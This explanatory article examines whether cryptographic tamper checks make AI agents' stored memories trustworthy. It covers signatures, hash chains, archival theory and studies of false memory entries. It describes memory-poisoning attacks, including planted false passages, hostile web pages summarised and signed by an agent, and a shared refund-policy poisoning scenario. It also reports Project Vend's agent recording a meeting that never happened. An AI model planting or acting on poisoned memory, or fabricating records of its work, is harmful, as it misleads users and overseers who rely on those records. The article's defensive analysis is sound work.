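# Tamper-evidence and truth in the stored beliefs of AI agents

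## What a tamper check proves about a stored belief

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by reading files, calling other software and taking actions, often across many sessions. The model by itself carries nothing from one session to the next, so developers give the agent a memory, a store of text that one session writes and another reads. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists factual knowledge, past interactions, preferences and traces of behaviour among the contents of these memories. A stored belief is an entry that later sessions read and act on as true. The term describes how the software uses the text and implies nothing about consciousness.

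An entry can mislead a later session because someone changed it or because it was wrong from the start. Long-established tools such as hashes, digital signatures and append-only logs make a record tamper-evident, meaning that a check can detect any later change, even if nothing prevented it. Several research groups now propose using these tools for agent memory. The tools help much less with entries that were wrong from the start.

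Suppose a software company runs a support agent. A customer mentions in a long email thread that her team is considering the enterprise plan. The agent misreads the thread and stores "this customer is on the enterprise plan", and the company's memory service signs the note. Three weeks later, in another session, the agent retrieves the note, confirms that the signature is valid, and promises the customer a four-hour response time that only enterprise customers pay for. She has always been on the standard plan, so the promise is a mistake, even though nobody attacked the system and all the security checks worked.

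### What each mechanism adds

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces one that is 32 bytes long. Changing "enterprise" to "standard" in the note produces a completely different fingerprint, and the design relies on it being infeasible to find two texts with the same one. If the company saved the note's fingerprint on Tuesday, a match three weeks later shows that the text is the same as it was then. The company has to store the fingerprint where anyone who might alter the note cannot change it. Hashing needs no secret, so an intruder who can rewrite both the note and the fingerprint can compute a new fingerprint that matches the altered text.

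Signatures close that gap with a secret key. The signer combines the key with the content to make a value that anyone can check against a matching public key, but that nobody can make without the secret one. This ties the exact text to a key, and through the key to whoever controls it, which in an agent system is often a piece of infrastructure. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, gives an example of a signed memory entry recording that a user prefers one Python testing tool to another. The signer field names the platform's memory service. The user doesn't sign the entry, just as the customer and the billing department sign nothing in the support case.

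The same specimen has a provenance block, a record of where the content came from. It links the entry to the user's original request, the planning step, the tool call that produced the content and the permission for the write. In the support case, a block like that would lead an investigator straight to the email thread, where a careful reader would spot the mistake, but it helps only if somebody reads the thread.

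A signer can put any date inside a signed note. With a trusted timestamp, an outside authority signs the note's hash together with the time on its own clock. Adams and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, call the result a "proof-of-existence", meaning evidence that some data existed before a particular time. The stamp therefore rules out the note's having been written later. The authority receives only the hash and never sees the sentence about the enterprise plan. Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, describe a similar scheme that lets a user confirm that a document existed in exactly its current form at the stated time. Its security depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values staying available.

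All of this protects entries one at a time. An intruder could still delete a whole entry, signature included, and leave no trace. A hash chain deals with deletion by mixing each entry *e* with the hash value before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ ‖ *h*ₙ₋₁)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. In a store of 1,000 entries, changing or removing number 40 changes *h*₄₀ and with it every value up to *h*₁₀₀₀. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, proposes this for every step an agent takes, hashing each thought, action and observation into a running root. (The survey calls the structure a Merkle audit tree, but the formula it prints is a chain.) Chains have two drawbacks. Checking entry 40 against the latest value means recomputing some 960 further hashes. And the keeper of the chain can rebuild it from entry 40 onwards, unless somebody outside holds a copy of a later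 value to compare.

Checking for tampering takes little computation with a Merkle log. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify one for public logs of web certificates, the files that let a browser confirm it has reached the right site. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains. Before hashing, it puts a zero byte in front of each entry and a one byte in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

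If the enterprise-plan note is the fourth of seven entries in a log, the operator can prove that it is there by providing three hashes: that of entry 3, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 7. The checker hashes the note, combines the result with each of these hashes in that order, and compares the outcome with the published root. With a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes. A consistency proof lets anyone who kept last month's root confirm that the operator has only added entries since then. For a million entries, that takes at most 21 hashes.

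Laurie and colleagues say plainly that certificate logs let interested parties notice a bad certificate but do not stop an authority from issuing one. A domain's owner knows which certificates she ordered, so she can watch the log and spot one she did not. The log ensures that she sees what everyone else sees, but the error is exposed by her own knowledge. Adding such a log to an agent's memory does not give anyone the owner's role. The customer knows which plan she pays for, but she never sees the agent's notes and so cannot spot an error in them.

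### Seven questions about one entry

Someone about to rely on the note might want to know several different things about it, and it helps to set them apart.

| Question | What can settle it | For the enterprise-plan note |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered it? | A signature, or a hash kept out of an editor's reach | Unaltered |
| Who wrote it? | A signature, as far as the key | The memory service's key |
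| When? | A trusted timestamp, as a latest possible date | That Tuesday at the latest |
| Is anything missing from the store? | A hash chain or Merkle log with a root held outside, for entries that reached the log | Nothing missing |
| Did the writer have permission? | An access rule applied at writing, with a signature to identify the writer | Yes |
| Was it true at writing? | The billing record for that Tuesday | False |
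| Is it true now? | The billing record today | False |

The last two rows involve no cryptography. Someone could also sign the billing record, which would help the session confirm that it was reading the real one, but the session would still need to compare the note with the record to check whether the note was true.

Permission is the row most likely to be mistaken for truth, because a system that enforces it appears to exercise judgement. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a memory engine with unusually strict permission rules. Each entry has a weight that governs how readily the agent retrieves it, and the database accepts a change of weight only if the signing key is active and unrevoked, the stated old weight matches the live one, and the change continues from the last link in the entry's chain. An outside reviewer can then tell an authorised change from a covert edit of the database.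 Saidi treats whether the entry deserved its weight as a separate question about the world. The paper distinguishes retention, authorization, integrity and truth, and holds that cryptography can support all of them except truth. Its list of adversaries includes "an honest but mistaken signer whose signed content is false", which describes the support agent.

In Saidi's own experiment, 500 false passages aimed at 100 questions were planted in the memory. MutMem considers only entries whose provenance verifies, and for all 100 questions some of the false passages passed that check. With no further filter, false passages appeared among the top five retrieved entries for 94 of the questions, and the agent answered 40 percent of the questions correctly. When retrieval also used labels from a detector of suspicious entries, no false passages appeared in the top five and accuracy rose to 65 percent.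 Removing the falsehoods therefore took a judgement about content. That judgement was narrow, because the detector looks for several passages in one session that open with the same unusual question-like wording, a mark of this particular attack. It would miss a single sincere but mistaken sentence about a customer's plan.

A more general approach is to ask whether the agent has evidence for an entry. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes two gates. One decides which claims become authoritative in the store, and the other checks a draft reply for support before the agent sends it. Both would improve on a signature alone, but the paper adds that its checks limit what an agent may claim and do not decide what is true. In the support case, the thread is the evidence on file, and a checker that misreads it the way the agent did will find the note well supported.

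### The ceiling

How much should a passed check raise anyone's confidence in the note? Let *p* be the chance that an entry was correct when the agent wrote it, and *t* the chance that someone has altered it since. Assume that altered entries are false, that tampering is as likely to hit a true entry as a false one, and that the check catches every alteration. Before the check, an entry is true only if it started out true and nobody touched it, so belief should stand at *p*(1 − *t*). A pass removes the altered entries from consideration, and what remains is

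*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *t*) = *p*.

With *p* = 0.90 and *t* = 0.02 (illustrative figures, not measurements), the check can raise confidence in the note from 0.882 to 0.90, but no higher. A longer key or a second signature from another service would not raise it further, and neither would verifying the note again in later sessions.

The calculation so far covers only whether the entry was true when it was written, but customers also change plans. If there is a 10 percent chance that the fact has changed since the agent recorded it, making the entry false, the ceiling drops to 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The signature on an out-of-date note still verifies. A session that reads "verified" and treats the note as 99 percent certain has therefore added 18 points of belief without evidence. This surplus is false authority, the extra belief that a claim gets from a seal that is no evidence for it.

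Tamper checks are more useful where tampering is more common, because the gain from a pass is *pt*. In a shared store where outsiders had altered half the entries, a pass would raise confidence in an entry from 0.45 to 0.90. In a store that only the company's own service can write to, *t* is probably tiny and nearly all the risk comes from *p*. Memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets false content into an agent's memory to influence later sessions, lowers *p* but leaves *t* unchanged when the agent itself writes the entry.

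The assumptions mostly make the check look more informative than it is. If the check catches only a fraction *d* of alterations, belief after a pass is *p*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *dt*), or 0.891 when *d* = 0.5. Altered entries can also be true. If a colleague notices the error and fixes the plan directly in the database, the entry is true but fails verification. If altered entries are true with probability *a*, the gain from a pass under perfect detection shrinks to *t*(*p* − *a*), which is negative when unauthorised edits are on average more accurate than the agent.

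### An old distinction

Archivists distinguish a record's reliability from its authenticity. In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), Duranti called a record reliable when a reader can treat it as the fact it stands for, and authentic when it is the document it claims to be. Reliability depends on how people made the record, including whether its form is complete (a date and a signature are the usual minimum) and how strictly rules governed its making. Authenticity depends on how people transmitted and kept it. Proving a record authentic makes it no more reliable than when it was made, so an official copy of a draft still has only the force of a draft.

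Duranti's examples start in the early Middle Ages. Under Roman practice, a notary or public officer put an obligation into writing, the parties signed, and the writer countersigned. Under Frankish practice, the parties spoke their agreement before witnesses. A royal judge wrote it down and sealed it later if anyone needed proof. Later generations relied on these documents because of the people who issued them. Seals and safe storage alone would have shown only that the parchment was the original.

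The article's modern example also fits agent memory. An electronic message composed without any controlled procedure does not become reliable when its keeper seals or time-stamps it. Duranti complained that keepers of electronic records were putting their effort into seals and timestamps while the making of records had become the sloppiest in history. In the terms of the calculation above, they were working on *t* and neglecting *p*. A careful keeper cannot make up for careless record-making afterwards. Under a 2008 framework for digital preservation, quoted in InterPARES Trust's terminology database, the person or organisation that creates a record is solely responsible for its reliability.

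Authenticity still matters because Duranti allows readers to presume that a record is truthful if it is both reliable and authentic. A seal therefore preserves whatever reliability the record had at the start. By the article's tests, the enterprise-plan note does well on promptness, since the agent wrote it within minutes, but badly on competence. Users need to know that the writer was competent to make the record, with a duty or a direct interest in getting it right, and nobody had given the support agent the job of determining who is on which plan.

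In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney drew a similar distinction in computer security. They separated internal consistency, whether the data obey the system's own rules, from external consistency, whether the data match the world. Software can enforce internal consistency, but a person has to check external consistency. For example, a company can count its stock and money and compare them with the figures in the computer, as the University of Cambridge teaching text *Commercial Security* explains. Clark and Wilson's paper prompted a workshop that October. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises the complaint behind it, that research had served the defence establishment's interest in secrecy at the expense of the integrity that businesses needed.

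Clark and Wilson's other safeguard was separation of duties. No single person carries out a whole transaction, so one person's mistake or fraud will conflict with another person's record. The support agent breaks this rule because it reads the thread, decides what the thread means, writes the note, and relies on the note three weeks later. A lookup in the billing system would check the note against the facts, as a stock count does, and would do so using a record the agent didn't write.

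For Clark and Wilson, "integrity" included whether data matched the facts, and many security writers still use the word that broadly. In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025) want information to be accurate as well as unaltered and consistent. They divide integrity into input, processing, storage and contextual integrity. Contextual integrity means that information flows in ways that respect the norms of its setting. In their scheme, the misread thread is a processing failure, because the input was good and the output was bad, while the signature on the note protects storage. They write, "Encrypting corrupted data just locks in errors." One of their examples is the Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's software calculated thrust in pound-seconds and NASA's navigation software expected newton-seconds. If those figures had been signed, the signatures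 would have verified despite the mismatch in units.

Saidi uses the narrow sense, in which integrity means that a check can detect any unauthorised change. Either usage is defensible, but problems arise when a vendor promises "memory integrity" in the narrow sense and a customer understands it in the broad sense.

*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024) defines a format for signed digital credentials such as degrees and licences, and states that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." The 2024 text was a draft, but the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, now counts the data model among its finished standards (*Verifiable Credentials Overview*, 2025). In a typical case, a university (the issuer) signs a credential stating that Pat is a graduate, and Pat (the holder)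 keeps it in a digital wallet and later presents it to an employer (the verifier). The employer first verifies the credential by checking that the file follows the specification, that the signature is good and, where the issuer publishes a status, that the credential is still in force. The employer then decides whether to accept this university's word on this point, for this purpose. The standard calls this second step validation and leaves its rules to the employer.

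In the support case, the Tuesday session is the issuer, the memory store is the holder and the later session is the verifier. Verification succeeds, but validation never happens because nobody wrote a rule for it. A sensible rule would be to accept statements about a customer's plan only when they come from the billing system. Under that rule, the later session would have set the note aside despite its valid signature.

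An employer trusts a university about its own graduates because the university is in a position to know. But when an agent reads back its own notes, the issuer and the verifier are the same system, and a valid signature traces the note to a source whose competence on the point nobody has examined. Content Credentials, the signed statements that some cameras attach to photographs, raise a similar question about their source. An issuer can revoke a credential through the status check, but somebody has to discover the error first, and revoking a note does not undo what the agent has since concluded from it. Undoing those conclusions is a job for truth-maintenance systems, which store the reasons for a belief so that software can withdraw it.

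### Where the seal gives way

So far we have assumed that the check catches every alteration. In practice, the share it catches, *d*, can fall well below 1.

A thief with the memory service's signing key can rewrite the enterprise-plan note and sign it again, and the forged note will verify. Saidi assumes uncompromised keys and lists recovery from a stolen one among the things MutMem does not attempt. Trusted timestamps limit the damage because the thief cannot obtain a stamp with last month's date, so entries stamped before the theft can still be told apart from later forgeries. Often an attacker does not need the key, because an agent that will read a hostile web page, summarise it and sign the summary gives the attacker's content a valid signature. As *MemLineage* (2026) points out, the signature shows who signed the entry, not what the agent derived it from.

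Omissions are harder to detect. Chains and Merkle logs reveal the removal of an entry that was once in the log, but an entry that never reached the log leaves no gap. Suppose the customer wrote again on Thursday to say that she was staying on the standard plan, and the agent recorded nothing. The store would still pass every audit. Certificate logs partially solve this by returning a signed timestamp when they accept a certificate, and anyone who has seen that timestamp can later demand proof of inclusion. This works because people outside the log hold the timestamps, but generally nobody outside holds one for an agent's private notes. Checks at retrieval are narrower still. Saidi notes that they cover only the evidence behind one response, so someone has to audit the whole store separately.

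Suppose instead that the agent did record the correction on Thursday, but an administrator restored Wednesday's backup on Friday. The restored store holds the false note without the correction. Every signature in it is valid, every chain is complete, and the root is the genuine one from Wednesday. The rollback can be detected only if someone outside the system kept Thursday's root, against which the consistency proof would fail. A dishonest log operator can also show different readers different versions of the log, each with valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party unless they have some way to compare what they have seen, which the specification does not define.

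Finally, a signature scheme can become insecure over time. It relies on a mathematical problem that people believe is hard, and sometimes they are wrong. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm, so the public cannot yet tell whether the weaknesses affect the schemes that sign agent memories, such as the Ed25519 signatures in MutMem. The companies say they see no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards. They have brought forward their own systems' migration, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

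Newer schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, though no production system was at risk. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their own migration. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concluded that readiness is now more about being able to swap algorithms than trusting any one of them.

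Stored beliefs are more vulnerable to a broken signature algorithm than ordinary web traffic is. A signature that authenticates a web connection has to resist forgery only for the few seconds the connection takes to open, while the signature on a memory entry has to resist it for as long as any session might read the entry, which could be years. The keeper of the store can renew old entries by signing or time-stamping them again under a newer algorithm, but has to do so before the old one is broken. After that, a forged entry looks the same as a genuine one, and a new time stamp on either proves only that it existed on the day it was stamped.

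## False entries that agents write without any attacker

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, had an agent run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius also had a tool for keeping notes to consult later, for example on balances and projected cash flow.

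On 31 March Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, although no such person existed. The next morning it announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model can't do this, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with that team that never took place, at which Claudius had supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. Claudius gave the staff the same explanation and went back to running the shop.

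If the notes tool had signed its entries, the signature on this one would have correctly certified that the text came from the tool and that nobody had edited it since. Claudius dealt with people through Slack and an email tool, so a complete, tamper-evident log of those two channels could still have helped, because it would have contained no trace of a meeting. But an investigator would have had to think of comparing the note with the log.

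The episode involved one agent built on a model that is now old, and Anthropic doesn't know what caused it. Most false entries are more ordinary.

### How errors get in

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), treats such errors as endogenous, meaning that they arise within the agent's own processing, and counts memory among five places where they occur. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the memory systems that chat assistants use. One user says that she has become fascinated by parrots and is reconsidering her old dislike of them, and the system stores "dislikes parrots". Another names her friends as Linda and Joseph, and the system stores Mark, a name the assistant had just mentioned by mistake. A third corrects the assistant, saying that his health has worsened to "poor", but the system still records that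 it improved to "good". In the last two cases the system kept the assistant's version over the user's, although the user was in a better position to know.

To find out where such errors start, Chen and colleagues checked several memory systems' entries against an annotated list of about 15,000 facts that the systems should have stored. The systems made errors both when extracting facts from a conversation and when updating existing entries. These errors accumulated and then carried over into the systems' answers.

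An update can also fail when the agent has the correct information. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrote a running summary of its situation after every step of a text-based simulation. One summary placed the agent in the bathroom and listed a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The simulation then reported that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The new summary corrected the room but kept the unknown substance, which survived several more rewrites despite repeated reports that the pot was empty. The claim eventually became vague and disappeared without being corrected, while the mistake about the room came back. The researchers picked this run after the fact, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

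If each version of that summary had been signed, every signature would have been valid. A reader might even mistake a dozen signed versions for separate confirmations that the pot was full, when each rewrite had copied the claim from the previous version.

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It examines an assistant that remembers conversations containing text and images. The assistant works in four stages: it writes a record of each turn of the conversation, updates older records by merging new ones into them, retrieves records when a question comes in, and answers. Using a small model with 4 billion parameters, it got 467 of 1,711 questions wrong. The researchers traced 394 of these failures by replacing the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checking whether the assistant then answered correctly. Retrieval accounted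 for 34 percent of the traced failures, writing for 18 percent and updating for 10 percent. The rest began at the answering stage.

Writing and updating, the two stages that leave something false or incomplete in the store, therefore caused wrong answers to about 110 questions, 6 percent of the total. The share of bad entries could be higher, since a bad entry causes a wrong answer only when somebody asks about it. Stronger models probably do better. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), whose tests included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, found that models rarely invent memories in normal use but do so more often over hundreds of consecutive updates. It also found bookkeeping especially sensitive to memory errors, because one missing or imagined transaction usually makes the final settlement wrong.

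### What a planted error does

Jiang and colleagues planted errors to see how an error travels from a record to an answer, which counting failures doesn't show. They used a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and started each time from a question that the assistant had answered correctly. For memory errors, they edited the records holding the answer. A "distortion" replaced the right value with a plausible wrong one, and an "omission" removed it. Other edits damaged image descriptions or made a merge drop a fact. They kept a memory edit only if the edited records no longer gave the right answer but other questions about the same turns could still be answered. For retrieval errors, they left the memory alone and changed which records the assistant saw.

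The researchers then replayed the rest of the conversation, with all its later merges, and asked the question again. Replaying can change an answer by chance, so for each memory edit they ran a control that reordered the same sentences without changing any fact.

| Planted error | Cases | Wrong after the error | Wrong after the control | Error still in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 133 | 45% | 2% | 80% |
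| Omission | 130 | 28% | 3% | 65% |
| Fact lost in a merge | 11 | 45% | 0% | 73% |
| Right record not retrieved | 289 | 45% | no control | memory unchanged |

Distortions raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points. In 97 percent of the resulting wrong answers, the assistant quoted the altered record as its evidence. Anyone who checked such an answer against the memory would have found a supporting record, and if the assistant had signed its records, the signature would have been valid. Omissions were less harmful, perhaps because a missing value is easier to notice than a wrong one.

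Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 points when no other record or image held the right fact, but by only 10 points when another source still supported the right answer. The two groups contained different questions, though that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A second record of the fact protected the answer, which a second signature on the first record could not have done. The second record has to be independent of the first, and the successive summaries of the pot were not independent of each other.

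### Tracing an error back to its source

*MemDoctor* is also the name of a repair method, in which the model that built the memory looks for its own mistakes. After answering a question, the model lists up to four facts that the answer needs and searches for them in reverse order of the stages:

1. If the retrieved records state all the facts but the answer doesn't follow from them, the model answers again.
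2. If a fact is missing from those records but appears in one that ranked lower in the search, the model retrieves again.
3. If only an earlier version of a record holds the fact, a merge lost it, and the model redoes the merge.
4. If no version holds it, the model rewrites the record from the original conversation.

The method accepts a diagnosis only if the cited evidence can be found in the memory. This rule matters because the model is a poor judge of its own records. In one planted omission, the original conversation stated that placing a warehouse near an airport can cut delivery lead times by 20 to 40 percent, but the record contained only "by a significant amount". When asked how much, the assistant answered "a significant amount", and on reflection the model found nothing to repair because the answer matched the record. A separate check detected the missing figure, and rewriting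 the record from the original turn restored it.

An earlier version of the method showed why the search needs to go step by step. The researchers gave the model the whole history of the memory at once and told it only that its answer was wrong. The model attributed the error to the answering stage in 74 percent of cases. The repairs that followed recovered 32 percent of the failures, compared with 31 percent for answering again with more care.

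The step-by-step search raised the small model's accuracy from 72.7 to 75.6 percent. It fixed 94 of the 467 wrong answers but broke 44 of the 1,244 correct ones, because the model had no way to distinguish them. The method did better on planted errors when the researchers told the model after each round whether its answer was wrong. It identified the right stage in 67 percent of 247 such failures and recovered the answer in 62 percent. For omissions, it found the source in 68 percent of cases but recovered the answer in only 30 percent.

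Without that feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of the distortions. If every record and earlier version gives the same false value, a check against the memory will pass, and so will a signature check. Jiang and colleagues conclude that finding such errors probably takes a signal from outside the memory. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the store is internally consistent but lacks external consistency.

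The researchers planted only one error at a time and discarded each repair before moving to the next question. They therefore did not measure whether a corrected record helps later sessions, or whether repairs introduce new errors as they accumulate.

### A tamper check at each stage

Hashes and signatures would have caught none of the errors described so far. They can, however, make the repair easier or harder:

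| Where the error starts | Would a hash or signature catch it? | Effect on the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | No, because the agent signs the wrong version | Helps if the log also covers the original conversation; hinders if the store accepts no correction |
| Updating | No, because the agent was allowed to make the change | Helps if earlier versions are kept, since the lost fact is in one of them |
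| Retrieval | No, because nothing in the store has changed | None; the agent searches again |
| Answering | No, for the same reason | None, unless the agent stores the wrong answer as a new entry |
| Nowhere: the fact went out of date | No, though a trusted timestamp shows how old the entry is | The correction has to replace the old entry at retrieval |

Repairing a write or update error requires the earlier conversations or versions of the record. Many memory systems keep only the latest summary, so they have nothing to rebuild a bad record from. A tamper-evident log keeps the conversations and versions in their original form.

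A tamper-evident log can make false entries harder to correct. An entry edited in place fails verification, so the correction has to be added as a new signed entry, and the old one stays in the log with a valid signature. Unless the retrieval software tracks which entry replaces which, the agent may retrieve two contradictory entries that both pass verification, or only the false one.

### Errors that outlast the conversation

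An error can also remain in memory long after it stops appearing in the agent's output. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Errors Become Memories* with 144 simulated conversations of 15 turns each. At the third turn, they replaced the assistant's reply with one of two versions that were identical except for one fact, which was right in one and wrong in the other.

A wrong reply can affect later turns if the memory system stores it or if the user takes it up in the next question. To separate these routes, the researchers chose independently which version of the reply the memory system received and which version the simulated user saw. This gave four runs of each conversation: one with no error, and three with the error entering through memory, through the user's question, or through both. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and OLMo3, and kept only conversations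 in which the wrong reply did enter memory (125 for Qwen2.5 and 120 for OLMo3).

One turn after the error, the runs with both routes repeated it in ordinary replies more often than the clean runs, by 58 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and 64 for OLMo3. Twelve turns after the error, the gap had shrunk to 4 and 7 points, so a user reading along would have thought the problem had gone away. But traces of the error lasted longer in memory, and a direct question about the fact could still bring it out. The route through memory contributed more to these lasting effects than the route through the user's questions.

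How long an error stayed in memory depended on the type of store. The error gradually faded when the system kept rewriting a single summary, but remained when the system stored each exchange as a separate entry. An append-only store is of the second type, so it will keep false entries as well as true ones. Fading is not evidence of correction, because a summary can also lose an error by dropping the subject, as happened with the pot, and it can lose true facts the same way.

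In another test with Qwen2.5, Xiao and colleagues intervened two turns after the wrong reply had taken effect. Restoring only the memory removed 70 percent of the remaining error, as measured by direct questions. Restoring only the conversation removed 28 percent, and restoring both removed 98 percent. The researchers already knew which fact was wrong and when it had entered, but the operator of a real system usually has to find this out.

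A signed history would let an operator prove that a restored copy of the memory is genuine and predates the error. But a tamper check can't distinguish this repair from the restored backup in the first section, so it will raise the same alarm. To avoid this, the operator can leave the later entries in the log and add a new one stating which of them no longer count.

### Errors that come back in new entries

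An error can also spread from one task to another when an agent uses its past work as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that work this way: one writes code to query hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one classifies attacks on networks of connected devices. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output closely resembled the stored output, even when that output was wrong. The researchers call this experience-following.

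They then compared different rules for what to store. Success rates, mostly with the model GPT-4o-mini, were as follows:

| What the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a fixed set of starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task it completes | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks whose output matches the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

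Two of the three agents performed worse with a complete, unaltered record of their own work than with a small fixed one. The best results came from comparing each output with the known answer before storing it. This check stands in for a careful human reviewer and raises *p* from the first section, the chance that an entry was correct when the agent wrote it. Using a language model as the reviewer gave mixed results.

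Deleting entries also helped, provided the judgement behind it was good. When Xiong and colleagues used the known answers to remove examples that had led to poor results, the hospital agent's accuracy rose from 38.9 to 42.7 percent. When they also removed rarely used examples, the agent kept about the same accuracy with 248 entries instead of 1,012. When a language model judged which examples had led to poor results, removing them cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

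Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, build on this work by studying derived entries, which an agent writes by summarising or reasoning from other content. They distinguish two ways an error can persist. In propagation, the agent retrieves a faulty rule and uses it again. In reproduction, the faulty rule shapes the agent's actions, the agent records them, and a later summary of those records produces the same rule as a new entry.

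Suppose the support agent from the first section derives the rule that any customer who asks about the enterprise plan is on it. Over the next month it promises 20 such customers a four-hour response time, and the log correctly records each promise. Someone then notices the rule and deletes it, but the 20 promises stay in the log. The next time the agent summarises its work, it may well conclude from them that customers who ask about the enterprise plan get four-hour responses. This new rule would have a valid signature, and so would every record it was based on. Wang and colleagues write that such records "preserve what occurred, without certifying that the agent's actions or explanations were correct."

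Their remedy is to keep the records of past tasks but not the rules. For each new task, the agent either reads relevant records directly or derives guidance from them, which it discards afterwards. The researchers tested this on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science, using three openly available models. After ten rounds of learning, this design solved 59.9 percent of new tasks on average, compared with 53.5 percent for agents that stored only task records, 49.0 percent for those that stored only derived rules, and 49.3 percent for those that stored both.

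A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent stored its guidance. On household chores, storing it cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 54.7 to 26.7 percent, but cut Qwen3-Coder-Next's only from 96.0 to 92.7 percent. The harm from keeping derived entries therefore varies widely between models.

These results show that stored rules can do harm, but not that reproduction is the reason, and the evidence for reproduction is weaker. A rule counts as "suspect" if the agent succeeded less often when it retrieved the rule. In most of six settings, rules derived from work done under a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But the agent may have retrieved suspect rules for harder tasks, which would also lower its success rate, so Wang and colleagues describe the finding as an association.

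They also tested false content directly, on 30 tasks in a simulated set of phone and computer apps. The agent solved 23 percent of the tasks with no supplied rules, 40 percent with correct rules and 20 percent with wrong ones. The difference between no rules and wrong rules is about one task. In this small test, then, the main harm of a wrong rule was that the agent missed the benefit of a correct one.

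### What to seal and what to replace

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent that learned from a stream of tasks by rewriting its memory in place reached 43.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 50.0 percent with an append-only store, where the agent could only add new lessons and the old ones stayed visible. It was 76.6 percent when the agent kept the raw records of its past work and wrote no lessons. *Useful Memories* attributes the losses to the lessons themselves, because the models group together cases that don't belong together, generalise too far, and build on earlier errors with each rewrite. An append-only store prevents the rewriting, but the agent can still add bad lessons to it.

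Raw records are therefore the better candidates for sealing. A signed transcript of the customer's email thread is evidence only that these messages arrived, which is what a later reader needs to repair the note about her plan. The note is an interpretation, and the system should be able to replace it. Wang and colleagues' design already works roughly this way, storing the outcomes of past tasks in an append-only file and discarding the guidance derived from them.

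If a system keeps derived entries, deleting a faulty entry leaves the entries derived from it in place. For their analysis, Wang and colleagues recorded which stored rules the agent could see during each task, and kept those identifiers even after deleting the rules. A tamper-evident log could hold the same information. Once someone found that a rule was wrong, they could use the log to list the later entries to re-examine, though the log would not itself reveal the error.

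## MemLineage: untrusted content that an agent signs as its own

Agents save many false entries to their memories on their own, but attackers can also plant them through the memory poisoning mentioned in the first section. An agent saves some of what it reads in web pages, documents and messages, so anyone who can get the agent to read their text has a chance of getting text into its memory without breaking into the system.

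In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, named "Memory & Context Poisoning" one of the ten main risks for AI agents, with the code ASI06 (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). A companion guide, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), covers short-term memory, which serves a single session, and long-term memory, which carries over to later ones. In one of its scenarios, an attacker corrupts the refund policies in a memory that several customer-service agents share, and the other agents then apply the wrong policy. The guide's table of threats lists remedies for memory poisoning, such as validating content, isolating sessions, controlling access to the memory and keeping snapshots to roll back to. The same table lists signed, unalterable logs as a remedy for a different threat, actions that nobody can trace afterwards.

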